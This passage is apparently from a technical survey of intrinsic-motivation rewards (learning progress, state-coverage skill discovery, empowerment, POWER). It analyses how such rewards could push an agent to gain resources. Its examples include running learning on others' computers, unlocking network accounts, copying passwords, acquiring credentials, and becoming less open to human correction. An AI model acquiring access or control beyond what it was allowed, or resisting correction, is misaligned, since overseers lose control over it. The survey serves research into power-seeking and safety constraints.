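In this example, the agent wants the sensor only while there is something to learn from it, and the running cost gives the agent a reason to stop. But if the sensor kept revealing new lights, the agent would never have reason to turn it off. Csaky wants agents to develop in the physical world rather than in a computer sandbox. That would remove the closed world that lets the reward run out. The limit also depends on the costs covering everything the agent uses. An agent that could run its learning on somebody else's computers would make the same progress without the computing counting against it.

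Csaky calls this proposal a working draft and reports no experiments. He says his prediction would be undermined by an agent that never invests despite clear gains, or one that always overinvests whatever the cost. He also considers an idealised limit in which the agent removes every bottleneck between itself and a finite world, but describes it as a conjecture about the mathematics, not a prediction about real systems. His first planned tests use simple simulated worlds in which researchers can narrow or widen an agent's sensors and watch whether it spends its budget on widening them. These tests would provide direct evidence on whether learning progress leads an agent to acquire resources.

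### A language model that picks its own exercises

A more modest use of learning progress is to decide what an agent should practise. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small language model of 248 million parameters in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the player picks things up and grows plants and animals. The agent chooses from goals it is given and doesn't invent its own. In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible, for example because the scene had no water to grow the plant that an animal needed. Only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest task.

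Testing the agent regularly on every goal would take too long, so MAGELLAN trains a second version of the same language model to read a goal and estimate the agent's chance of success. It then compares the present estimate with an earlier one:

$$\text{absolute learning progress} = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

where $C(g)$ is the estimated chance of achieving goal $g$. If the estimate has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, the goal scores 0.3. An impossible goal and a mastered one both score about zero. The program mostly picks goals in proportion to their scores and sometimes picks at random. Because it estimates from the wording of goals, practice on one goal also changes its estimates for similar ones.

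With 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached 90% success on every type of goal without help from experts. A method that used goal groups defined by experts learned faster, mainly because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once.

In one of their tests, learning progress ran out too early. After 50,000 episodes the agent could pick things up and grow plants but had yet to master growing animals. Its estimated progress was zero on every goal, so it had to pick goals at random to find the next ones it could learn. A reward that has fallen to zero may therefore mean that the agent has mastered everything it can, or only that it hasn't yet found the next thing it could learn.

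Taking the absolute value makes the program return to goals the agent is forgetting, but it also removes the ceiling on total progress. If the agent's chance of success rises from 0 to 0.9, falls to 0.2 and rises to 0.9 again, the absolute changes add up to 2.3, although the agent has gained only 0.9. An agent rewarded for this total could therefore gain extra reward by forgetting and relearning. MAGELLAN avoids this by using the progress score only to choose the next goal. The policy's reward is 1 for achieving that goal and 0 otherwise. As in Go-Explore, the preference for learnable things is in the search procedure, so the experiment is no evidence that the policy itself seeks them. Gaven and colleagues also warn against generalising from a small model in a controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world.

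### Training a policy to learn quickly

Elmoznino and colleagues do train the policy on the reward. They want an agent that explores well in a new environment, so they train it in many environments with different hidden rules. Each episode has a new environment and no task reward.

Measuring learning progress has usually required retraining a predictor throughout every episode, which is slow. One alternative uses a model that has already learned to adapt to its context, as language models do, and keeps that model fixed. The reward for an observation is how much worse the model predicts the rest of the episode when that observation is hidden from it.

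They prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can measure information gain without bias in every environment. Their own reward is biased by an extra term, which arises because seeing where the agent is now helps to predict where it will be next, even if it reveals nothing about the rules. This bias becomes negligible over long episodes in simpler problems where the result of an action doesn't depend on the agent's current state. They report that policies trained with the method explored optimally in controlled experiments.

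Of the systems in this section, this one comes closest to training a lasting disposition. The policy sees only its history and current state, so it can explore without the reward. The reward runs out within an episode as the agent works out the rules, but the next episode has new rules, so training keeps reinforcing exploration, as in the maze with counts that reset. Here, exploration is a search for information the agent can learn from. Nothing carries over between episodes, so the agent has no reason to gather anything for later episodes. Within an episode, though, it would have a reason to collect a key if the locked room were the best place to learn how its world works.

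## Unsupervised skill discovery: rewards for spreading out

An agent rewarded for learning progress has no reason to return to a room once it can predict everything there. A reward for *state coverage*, meaning how widely and evenly the agent visits the states it can reach, still makes that room worth visiting, however well the agent knows it. Researchers use such rewards to prepare an agent before anyone has chosen its task. Some train it to visit everything, and others train it to perform many distinct skills, such as walking, hopping and turning.

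### Visiting every state equally

In a world without any reward, an agent can still learn to spread its visits as evenly as possible. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, made this a precise objective. If $d(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, they maximise the entropy

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s)$$

Entropy is zero for an agent that never leaves one state. It reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when the agent divides its time equally among all $N$ states it can reach, so the maximum rises with the number of reachable states. In the maze of forty squares the maximum is $\ln 40 = 3.69$. If the agent fetches the key, the storeroom's twelve squares raise it to $\ln 52 = 3.95$. That gain of 0.26 is as large in the ten-thousandth episode as in the first, whereas a bonus based on lifetime counts would have faded. Twelve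 more squares add less to a larger maze, only 0.0003 to one of 40,000 squares, although doubling any maze adds 0.69.

The result also depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes whether the agent is carrying the key, there are 40 states without the key and 52 with it. An agent that spread its time evenly over all 92 would carry the key 57% of the time. This objective gives the agent a reason to get the key but not to keep it permanently.

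In each round, Hazan and colleagues' algorithm estimates $d(s)$, the share of its time the agent spends in each state $s$, and sets a reward of roughly $-\ln d(s)$. A state with 1% of the visits gets a reward of 4.6, and one with 20% gets 1.6. The algorithm then trains a new policy on that reward and adds it to a growing mixture. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture's entropy over states gets as close to the maximum as the designer likes, provided that each round's training and estimates are accurate enough. In a test with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the agent reached more distinct positions in a fixed time as the mixture grew.

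Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, let the designer choose a target distribution $p^*(s)$, which is uniform if there is no reason to prefer any state. The reward is

$$r(s) = \ln p^*(s) - \ln \rho(s)$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the share of time the policy currently spends in $s$. With a uniform target over forty squares, a square that takes up half the agent's time earns −3.0 and one that takes up 0.1% earns 3.2. Once the agent matches the target, every square earns zero. The pressure to explore remains, however, because any square the agent neglects starts to earn a positive reward again. Random network distillation's bonus also falls to zero in the end, but an agent that then stays in one room loses nothing by it. Lee and colleagues argue that prediction-error methods therefore don't settle on a policy that explores, even though they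 visit many states during training.

Their own method does not settle without a correction. The policy moves towards states to which the model of past visits assigns low probability, the model is updated with the new visits, and the policy moves away again. In a small grid world, the agent swung between the left and right halves. They fix this by keeping the earlier policies and picking one at random at the start of each episode. Hazan and colleagues' mixture works the same way, so the policies cover the states evenly as a collection, but any one of them may head for the same corner every time.

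Both papers use discounting or fixed-length episodes, which limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026) instead maximise the long-run entropy of the agent's state visits, and calculate the policy without repeatedly running the agent to count them. They tested the method only in deterministic grid worlds. In principle, an objective that counts only the long run would make it worth opening a door that stays open, however long it took to open.

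### A reward for telling skills apart

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) trains one network to perform many skills. Its method, DIAYN, draws a skill number $z$ at random at the start of each episode and gives it to the policy for the whole episode. A second network, the *discriminator*, predicts the skill from each state the agent visits. The policy earns reward when the prediction is good, so it learns to visit different states for different skills.

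The reward comes from the *mutual information* between states $S$ and skills $Z$, which is how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill. The same quantity, applied to actions, underlies empowerment. In symbols,

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z\mid s) - \ln p(z)\big]$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the skill beforehand, and $H(Z\mid S)$ is what remains after seeing the state. Calculating $p(z\mid s)$ exactly would mean adding up over all states and skills, so DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate $q(z\mid s)$ instead. This can make the total too low on average but never too high. The reward at each step is then

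$$r = \ln q(z\mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

With 50 equally likely skills, $-\ln p(z) = \ln 50$, or about 3.91. The first term is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and the reward can't exceed 3.91. The reward is 0 when the discriminator guesses at chance, 3.22 when it gives the correct skill a probability of 50%, and 3.90 when it gives it 99%. Once the skills are that easy to tell apart, moving them further apart can add at most 0.01 to the reward per step.

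DIAYN also rewards random actions, with a weight of 0.1. A skill that acts randomly will wander into another skill's states unless it has space around it, so this term pushes skills apart. The effect weakens as the world grows. For two skills that divide an $N \times N$ grid, Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that the shortfall caused by the border is $\ln 4/(2N)$ before weighting, which is 0.069 on a 10 × 10 grid and 0.007 on a 100 × 100 grid.

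The term $-\ln p(z)$ is a constant, the same for every skill, but Eysenbach and colleagues keep it partly because it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator beats chance, "encouraging the agent to stay alive". Without it, every step would earn zero or less, and the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible.

DIAYN's objective need not reward access to new places. Mutual information can also be written as $H(S) - H(S\mid Z)$, the evenness of coverage overall minus the evenness within each skill. With two skills, each can cover half of the forty squares, which gives $\ln 40 - \ln 20 = 0.69$. If the agent opens the storeroom, each skill can cover 26 squares, which gives $\ln 52 - \ln 26$, again 0.69. Both terms rise by the same amount, so the key adds nothing to the objective.

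With 50 skills, the key does increase the reward the agent can get. Forty squares are too few to give each skill its own, so even in the best arrangement two skills must share each of ten squares. The discriminator then has to guess between two skills 40% of the time, and the average reward is at most 3.63. The storeroom gives every skill its own square and raises the maximum to 3.91. A second storeroom would not raise it further. DIAYN therefore rewards gaining space only until there is enough room for all the skills, and the designer sets that limit by choosing how many skills to train.

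In one DIAYN experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway but spread out in the room, where the discriminator could tell them apart.

Lee and colleagues explain why DIAYN lacks pressure to go further. When they extend state marginal matching to a group of policies, each policy's reward contains DIAYN's two terms plus $\ln p^*(s)$ and $-\ln \rho(s)$. DIAYN leaves out $-\ln \rho(s)$, which rewards the agent for going where it rarely goes.

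### Making distance count

Mutual information depends only on whether skills can be told apart, so a robot can score well by holding 50 slightly different poses. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces it with a measure that also depends on how far apart the skills' states are. The measure uses *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This distance works even when the agent sees only camera images, where comparing pixels would mean little.

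A network $\phi$ turns each state into a short list of numbers, its position on a kind of map. Consecutive states may be at most 1 apart on the map, so two states can never be further apart there than the number of steps between them. Each skill $z$ is a direction on the map, and its reward is the progress made in that direction:

$$r = (\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t))\cdot z$$

Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))\cdot z$, because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. Here, though, the total depends on where the agent finishes. An agent that moves one unit per step in its assigned direction for 200 steps earns 200, so it is rewarded for continuing long after a discriminator could have identified the skill.

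The map network trains on the same objective as the policy, so when it has only a few numbers to work with, they come to represent the directions in which the agent can travel furthest. For Ant, with two numbers, it learned the robot's position on the ground and left out most details of its legs.

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments:

- Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, which gave the agent direct measurements of the robot's body;
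- Quadruped and Humanoid, which gave it only images of 64 × 64 pixels;
- Kitchen, also with images only, where a robot arm could do things such as open a cabinet or move a kettle.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. To measure coverage for the walking robots, they ran 48 randomly chosen skills and counted the patches of ground these reached. In Kitchen they counted how many of six tasks the skills happened to complete. METRA had the best coverage in most comparisons, and it was the only method that learned to move around in Quadruped and Humanoid. Pure exploration methods, including random network distillation, did reasonably well in Kitchen but failed to cover the ground even in Ant. Park and colleagues attribute this to the nearly endless combinations of joint angles and speeds, so such a method can keep finding new states without going anywhere.

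METRA can underestimate how far away a place is when returning is quicker than getting there. The distance on its map can't exceed the shorter of the two journeys. Suppose it takes thirty steps to fetch the key and enter the storeroom, but only two to walk from there to the start. If the state records only the agent's position, the storeroom counts as at most two steps away. Park and colleagues expect this to do little harm in their environments, where most movements are easy to reverse.

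Another method from the same year gives a larger reward for what the agent can't yet do. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) assigns larger distances to changes that are hard to make with the agent's current skills, and reduces the reward for changes that have become easy. Its simulated robots learned both to move around and to manipulate objects. The reward encourages the agent to extend its control to whatever it doesn't yet control and, like a learning-progress reward, shifts to new targets as the agent masters old ones.

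### Longer corridors and extra closets

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 21 squares. It could unlock the doors at both ends, each leading to ten more squares, or unlock twenty closets of one square each beside its starting point. Either choice gives it 41 squares. The table shows the highest possible score under each objective, assuming two skills for DIAYN and METRA and enough time to reach every square.

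| Objective | Corridor only | Doors at the ends unlocked | Closets unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 3.04 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| DIAYN, reward per step | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| METRA, distance per skill | 10 | 20 | 10 |

State entropy rewards any increase in the number of reachable states, while METRA rewards only increases that let the agent get further away. METRA's score grows in proportion to the corridor's length, and entropy grows with the logarithm of that length. Lengthening the corridor adds nothing to DIAYN's reward, which can already reach its maximum in the original one. If the locked places were accounts on a computer network, an entropy reward would favour opening as many as possible, while METRA's would favour those that take many steps to reach and to leave. No one has tested either reward on a network, and in both cases whether an account counted at all would depend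 on what the designer included in the state.

### Skills nobody asked for

A reward for variety doesn't distinguish useful skills from harmful ones, and some harmful ones are very easy to recognise. DIAYN's half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, but also to flip and fall over, and its one-legged hopper learned to dive. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in every direction. A fall does no damage in simulation, but it can break a real robot.

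With state marginal matching, the designer can give dangerous states a low target probability. Lee and colleagues did this in a simulated robot-arm task, giving low probability to states in which the block had fallen off the table. This discourages a state without forbidding it. If one of the forty squares has a hundredth of the weight of each of the others, a policy that matches the target exactly still spends about one step in 3,900 there.

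Other methods adjust the reward according to a judgement of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues score states with large pretrained models and weight the skill reward by those scores. This removed the flipping and rolling and kept the agent out of hazardous areas. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) trains a network on videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour and uses it to guide skill learning. The videos came from the agent's own environment, and according to the paper, such videos are not readily available in practice.

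Human judgements can do the same job. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) learns people's preferences between behaviours and adds them to the skill objective with a weight $\alpha$. In simulated rooms where robots should avoid hazards or push a box around, it found skills in line with those preferences in most cases. A negative $\alpha$ rewards behaviour that people disfavour, and the method could then find skills "contrary to human value". The paper recommends keeping the weight positive.

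Work from 2026 tries to reduce human effort. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) lets the agent explore for variety, then asks people to label types of behaviour, such as running or jumping, instead of comparing pairs. *COLLIE* (2026) steers skills with a few human labels, needs no further training for the guidance, and aims to avoid hazardous exploration.

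Constraints are stricter than weights, and an earlier framework, safety-aware skill discovery, let users define them in advance. *SLIM* (2024) trains a robot arm with several *critics*, networks that each predict a different reward, so safety and variety can be scored separately. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) applies skill discovery to real robots. The user writes a cost function that is positive only in unsafe states, and the method requires the expected discounted sum of future costs to stay at or below zero for every skill. However, if safe states have negative costs, they can offset the cost of an unsafe one. For example, if an unsafe state costs 0.5 and each safe step afterwards costs −0.1, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the sum from the unsafe state onwards is $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$, which the constraint allows. Setting the cost of safe states to exactly zero would prevent this.

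These methods mostly deal with falls, collisions and hazardous areas, which a person can recognise in a video or define in advance. Unwanted acquisition is harder to identify. Copying a password may look like any other file operation, and whether it is harmful depends on what the agent does later. I expect labels and constraints to help only with the forms of acquisition that someone has thought of.

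### When a task takes over

Skill discovery is usually a first stage of training, and the reward for spreading out normally ends with it. Eysenbach and colleagues tried two ways of using the skills to learn a task. In the first, they picked the skill that scored best on the task and continued training it on the task reward alone. It learned faster than a network starting from scratch. They also kept the network that forecasts future reward, which was still forecasting how recognisable the skill would be. The old reward can therefore influence the first updates, until training on the task reward corrects the forecasts.

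In the second, a new network, the *meta-controller*, chose which skill to run for the next 10 or 100 steps and learned from the task reward. This let the half-cheetah jump hurdles and Ant walk to a series of waypoints, tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. In METRA's version of this test, Park and colleagues froze the skills and let the controller choose a new one every 25 or 50 steps. The controller was never rewarded for coverage, so nothing in its training favors skills that take the robot further than the task requires. But if reaching a distant resource would help with the task, the skills make that resource easier to get.

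METRA's skills can also reach a goal without any further training. The agent computes the direction on the map from its current state to the goal, scales it to length 1 and runs the skill for that direction. Because of the scaling, no skill corresponds to standing still, so an agent close to its goal keeps moving, just in a new direction. The reward for distance has left it with a habit of moving, but not a preference for going far, since the goal redirects the movement.

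State marginal matching keeps more of the original drive because it reuses the exploration itself. Lee and colleagues took policies trained to spread out and measured how quickly they found goals they hadn't been told about. Their success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's, and they matched its performance in a quarter of the episodes. On D'Claw, a real robot hand with three fingers, policies trained in simulation turned a knob further in both directions than the alternatives did, without receiving any reward. The policies thus kept exploring after the reward was gone. But they were exploring the same kinds of states they had trained on, so the results don't show whether they would also seek out unfamiliar ones.

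## Empowerment: control as the thing rewarded

Skill discovery rewards an agent for the states its skills visit, whereas *empowerment* measures the states an agent could bring about, whether or not it ever does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a single measure for any creature that senses and acts. Sugar helps a bacterium, rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, in each case by giving them more options. Of the objectives considered so far, empowerment comes closest to rewarding possession itself.

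### Actions as a message

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of $n$ actions and reads its sensors $n$ steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information the reading could carry about the actions:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Here $a^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $I$ is the mutual information that DIAYN used for skills, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the sequences. Because of the maximum, the value depends on what the agent could do from state $s$, not on what it then does.

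If the result of every action is certain and the agent sees the whole state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after $n$ steps. Suppose an agent on a grid has five actions (stay, or move one cell up, down, left or right) and $n = 2$. It has 25 possible action sequences, but many end in the same cell, such as up-then-left and left-then-up.

| Starting cell | Cells the agent could be in after two steps | Empowerment |
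|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Sealed cell | 1 | 0 bits |

Empowerment depends on how reliably the agent's actions produce outcomes, as well as on how many different outcomes they can produce. A lever that always goes to the position the agent chooses gives 1 bit. If it ends up in the wrong position one time in ten, it gives 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, it gives zero, although both positions still occur. Television static also gives zero, because no action affects it.

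An agent can use empowerment as a planning rule. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), the agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest value. It used a horizon of five steps, enough to take neighbouring rooms into account. A drive of this kind is written into the program, and a policy can learn it only if training uses $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ as a reward.

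### Keys, levers and mirrors

The grid agent stands against a wall, directly in front of a locked door, with open floor behind it. Without the key, it can be in any of 9 cells after two steps, which is 3.17 bits. With the key, it can also be in the doorway or the cell just beyond, which makes 11 cells and 3.46 bits. The agent receives the extra 0.29 bits as reward at every step it stands there holding the key, and unlike a novelty bonus, this reward doesn't fade. The key adds nothing when the agent is three or more steps from the door, but a longer horizon would widen the area in which it adds reward.

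Extra floor space brings diminishing returns, as it does for an agent rewarded for state entropy, but extra independent controls don't. An agent that can set ten two-position levers within its horizon has $2^{10}$ possible outcomes, or 10 bits, and an eleventh lever adds another full bit. The reward therefore favours things that multiply the agent's options, as a second machine or a second set of credentials might.

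Empowerment has an upper limit, because the sensor reading can't carry more information about the actions than the actions contain. With $a$ actions and $n$ steps the limit is $n\log_2 a$, or 4.64 bits for the grid agent, however many keys it holds. Only a longer horizon or a larger set of actions raises the limit, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to add to its own actions if it could. According to Klyubin and colleagues, an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a better place or by changing its own sensors and actuators. Their experiments studied the second way, using an evolutionary algorithm to breed sensors for a simulated agent.

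Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that empowerment measures both an agent's control and its ability to perceive that control. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature in total darkness that can make a flash its own eyes can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve the eyes and the flash even if they had no other use. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell mentions two similar shortcuts, a command that echoes text back to the agent and a mirror. Either could give an agent a high score with almost no power over anything else, so he prefers to measure control over the state of the world. This removes the shortcuts but makes the objective more worrying, because a high score then requires control over the world itself.

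Designers can also limit which sensors are used to calculate empowerment. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), using only location sensors makes the agent care only about influencing its own future location. Leaving out bank balances and user accounts would remove any direct reward for controlling them, though the agent might still want them as a means of moving around.

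### Estimating it with a decoder

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute". Five actions over ten steps already give almost ten million sequences, and an agent that sees camera images has too many states to count. In 2015 Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende showed how to approximate empowerment with neural networks. A *decoder* network $q$ looks at the outcome and guesses which actions produced it, and the estimate is

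$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a^n\mid s') - \log_2 p(a^n)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the outcome. DIAYN's discriminator is the same device with skills in place of actions, so this estimate too is never too high on average. It falls short by the *divergence* between the decoder's guesses and the true probabilities, a quantity that is zero only when the two match.

Suppose an agent picks one of four exits at random, and each leads to a different room. If a decoder gives the correct exit a probability of 80%, the estimated empowerment is 1.68 bits. With a perfect decoder, the estimate is 2 bits, the true value. Training the decoder therefore raises the estimate by 0.32 bits, although the agent still has the same four exits.

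### Where empowerment and POWER agree and part

POWER, the measure in the power-seeking theorems, also scores a state by what an agent could do from it, as empowerment does, but it averages the best achievable return over many reward functions. In simple cases the two measures rank states in the same order. If an agent can choose among $m$ permanent end states one step away, with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is $m/(m+1)$ and one-step empowerment is $\log_2 m$. At the fork described earlier, A has a POWER of 1/2 and zero empowerment, while J has a POWER of 3/4 and 1.58 bits of empowerment.

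POWER and empowerment both rise with $m$, but POWER levels off. Going from 99 end states to 999 raises POWER from 0.990 to 0.999 and empowerment from 6.6 to 10.0 bits. The 900 extra options are worth almost nothing on average to an agent with some ordinary goal, but an agent rewarded for empowerment would still give up a good deal to get them.

The order itself can change with the horizon, as these cases show:

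| What the agent can do from the state | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment | POWER at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between 2 permanent end states | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Take one forced step, then choose among 99 permanent end states | 0 | 6.63 bits | 0.941 |
| Choose one of 10 rooms, each of which leads straight to the same end state | 3.32 bits | 0 | 0.541 |

One-step empowerment ranks the ten rooms highest and the 99 end states lowest. Two-step empowerment reverses that order. POWER counts the whole discounted future, so it gives most of its weight to where the agent can stay. Turner's main complaint about empowerment in his dissertation is that it needs an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. He suggests that one might instead measure the capacity between actions and whole sequences of states, but he thinks POWER suits such environments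 better.

POWER is also much less sensitive to position than two-step empowerment. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. On open floor a corner is four steps from a cell with the full 13 destinations, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ their POWER differs by at most 0.04, while their two-step empowerment differs by 1.12 bits. An agent rewarded for two-step empowerment therefore has a reason to stay out of the corner permanently, but a patient agent with an ordinary goal has hardly any general reason to avoid a corner it can walk out of.

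POWER and empowerment differ in two other ways. POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged, and if the only one is a reward for being shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Empowerment doesn't depend on reward functions and counts every outcome the sensors can distinguish equally, so a choice among nine wall colours counts as much as a choice among nine careers. POWER also assumes a policy that reacts to events. The usual definition of empowerment, given in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), uses an "open-loop" action sequence, which the agent fixes in advance, so it leaves out control that comes from correcting mistakes along the way.

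In practice, POWER describes what would help agents that want something else, whereas an agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks control by construction.

### Does ordinary learning maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* makes the bolder claim that an ideal agent learning from ordinary reward also ends up maximising empowerment. The paper covers AIXI, a mathematical ideal that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world and plans perfectly, and Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions instead of searching every plan.

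1. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$. It picks the action with the highest estimated return, less a penalty $\lambda\ln(\pi^*/\zeta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.
2. Hayashi and Takahashi identify $\zeta$ with the decoder in the variational estimate, and $\pi^*$ with the true probabilities that the decoder tries to match. The estimate then equals $I - D$, where $I$ is the mutual information and $D$ is the divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\zeta$, summed over the steps ahead.
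3. As Self-AIXI learns, its behaviour approaches AIXI's and $D$ shrinks to zero.
4. The variational estimate therefore reaches its maximum, and so the ideal agent maximises empowerment.

The last step doesn't support the conclusion. When $D$ is zero, the estimate equals $I$, whether $I$ is large or small. In the sealed cell, all 25 action sequences lead to the same outcome, so a decoder that gives each sequence a probability of 1/25 is exactly right. The divergence is zero and the bound is tight, but the agent has no control. A shrinking divergence means that the estimate has become more accurate, as with the decoder and the four exits, but the agent may not have moved anywhere with more exits.

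For that, the agent would have to choose actions because they raise $I$, but $I$ doesn't appear in its decision rule. Once $\zeta$ matches $\pi^*$, the penalty vanishes and the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected reward, even if that means entering the sealed cell. The paper's appendix states that the penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged and that setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers the original Self-AIXI, so Hayashi and Takahashi added the term that becomes an empowerment bonus. Any power-seeking that remains in the limit is there because it serves the reward, which is the instrumental explanation they set out to supplement.

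Step 2 equates a decoder with a policy without showing when they coincide. A decoder infers past actions from an outcome, while a policy chooses the next action from a history. The paper's notation also treats the agent's history, which includes its actions, as the outcome. Taken literally, the outcome would then always reveal the actions, and the agent in the sealed cell would score the full 4.64 bits.

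Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate the intrinsic drive with a choice between two regions that have equal short-term reward, one of which offers more control. An empowerment-seeking agent prefers that region, but only because they assume it already has the drive. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

### The comfort zone

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, trained agents on an empowerment reward. Their grid world had lava that ended the episode, ice on which the agent slid at random, and a narrow gap out of the starting corner. They used a simple agent that kept a table of what each action did in each square, and ran it five times for 10,000 steps under each of several rewards. With a reward for information gain, the agent discovered the most but died often, because it kept trying to learn the ice's unpredictable effects. With a reward for empowerment,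 it stayed in its starting state and never died. Adding the two rewards gave the most discoveries per death.

The set-up largely explains why the empowerment agent stayed put. It looked one step ahead and had three actions: forward, turn left and turn right. Its state included the direction it faced, so even against a wall the three actions had three different results. The starting square therefore already offered $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, the maximum for one step and three actions, and no other square could offer more. The agent's model also began by treating all outcomes of an untried action as equally likely, which made every unvisited square look as unpredictable as ice. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead and whose model includes what keys do. Cannell's survey of earlier work reports that agents driven by approximations of empowerment used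 keys, blocked lava and escaped predators in small grid worlds.

Mantiuk and colleagues then used Dreamer, an agent that learns its own model of the world from images. It explored the whole corner room but never got through the gap. In predictable worlds it settled into what they call a "comfort zone", near the start or far from walls and lava. With the same reward, it roamed continuously in worlds where walls or balls moved at random, because standing still no longer preserved its influence.

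They also pretrained agents on each reward, then moved them to new layouts with only a task reward. Agents pretrained on empowerment did better in unpredictable worlds, and those pretrained on novelty or information gain did better in predictable ones. These results show how useful the pretraining was, but not whether the agents still kept their options open after the empowerment reward stopped, which is the question that bears on disposition.

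An agent may also lose adaptability as it gains control. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (Sensorimotor AI, 2026) summarises a talk in which Abel defines *plasticity*, roughly how far an agent's observations shape what it does, as the exact mirror image of empowerment, and proves that no agent can maximise both. An agent that maximised its control would have to become less open to influence, including human correction.

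### Control over what to remember

In these grid worlds nothing outlasts an episode. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing*, apply the idea to something that does, a library of concepts that an agent carries from one environment to the next. Their *representational empowerment* measures how many different future models of the world the agent could build by editing its present one. Where they can't calculate it exactly, a program called the Curator scores each candidate concept $\sigma$ by

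$$\hat V(\sigma) = q(\sigma)\sum_{g}\big[\hat p(g\mid M\cup\{\sigma\}) - \hat p(g\mid M)\big] - \lambda c_\sigma$$

where $q$ is the estimated chance that the concept is valid, $M$ is the current model, $\hat p$ is the measured success rate on a goal $g$ that is currently out of reach, and $c_\sigma$ is the cost of keeping the concept.

Suppose a concept is 90% likely to be valid and raises two blocked goals from 0 to 0.5 each, with a penalty of 0.2. The Curator accepts it because it scores $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. A duplicate unlocks nothing new and scores −0.2. This form of acquisition extends past one episode, but it stops when the sampled goals are within reach, and the Curator discards redundant or narrow concepts before moving on. In a planning domain where a language model proposed the concepts, the method produced smaller libraries that transferred better to new tasks, and removing the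 empowerment score eliminated the benefit. The preference for acquiring is in the Curator's scoring rule, where a designer can raise the penalty or shorten the list of goals.

### Empowering people instead

If control helps with almost any goal, a machine with no information about people's goals could still help them by raising their empowerment instead of its own. Cannell bases a proposal for safe AI on this idea. He argues that a selfish and an altruistic system could have nearly the same design and differ only in whose empowerment they maximise. He cites a grid-world experiment by Franzmeyer and co-authors in which an assistant with no information about its leader's reward learned to open a door for the leader and to get out of the way. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the leader from entering a tunnel with few options, even though the high reward was at the far end.

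Cannell concedes that an altruistic agent would also begin by seeking power for itself, because power would make it better able to help others. Its early plans would look much like a selfish agent's, and he thinks people would struggle to tell the two apart by what they said or did. An agent given an altruistic target would therefore still acquire power as a means of helping, even though it would no longer seek power for its own sake.

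The replies to his post concentrate on the difference between having options and using them. One critic expects such a machine to favour people accumulating resources and never spending them. Another points to people who deliberately close off options, such as tourists in a deep-sea submarine or a protester tied to a tree. The same problem appears in the grid. Moving from open floor to the corner reduces a person's two-step empowerment by 1.12 bits, so a helper that maximises that number should stop someone who wants to go there.

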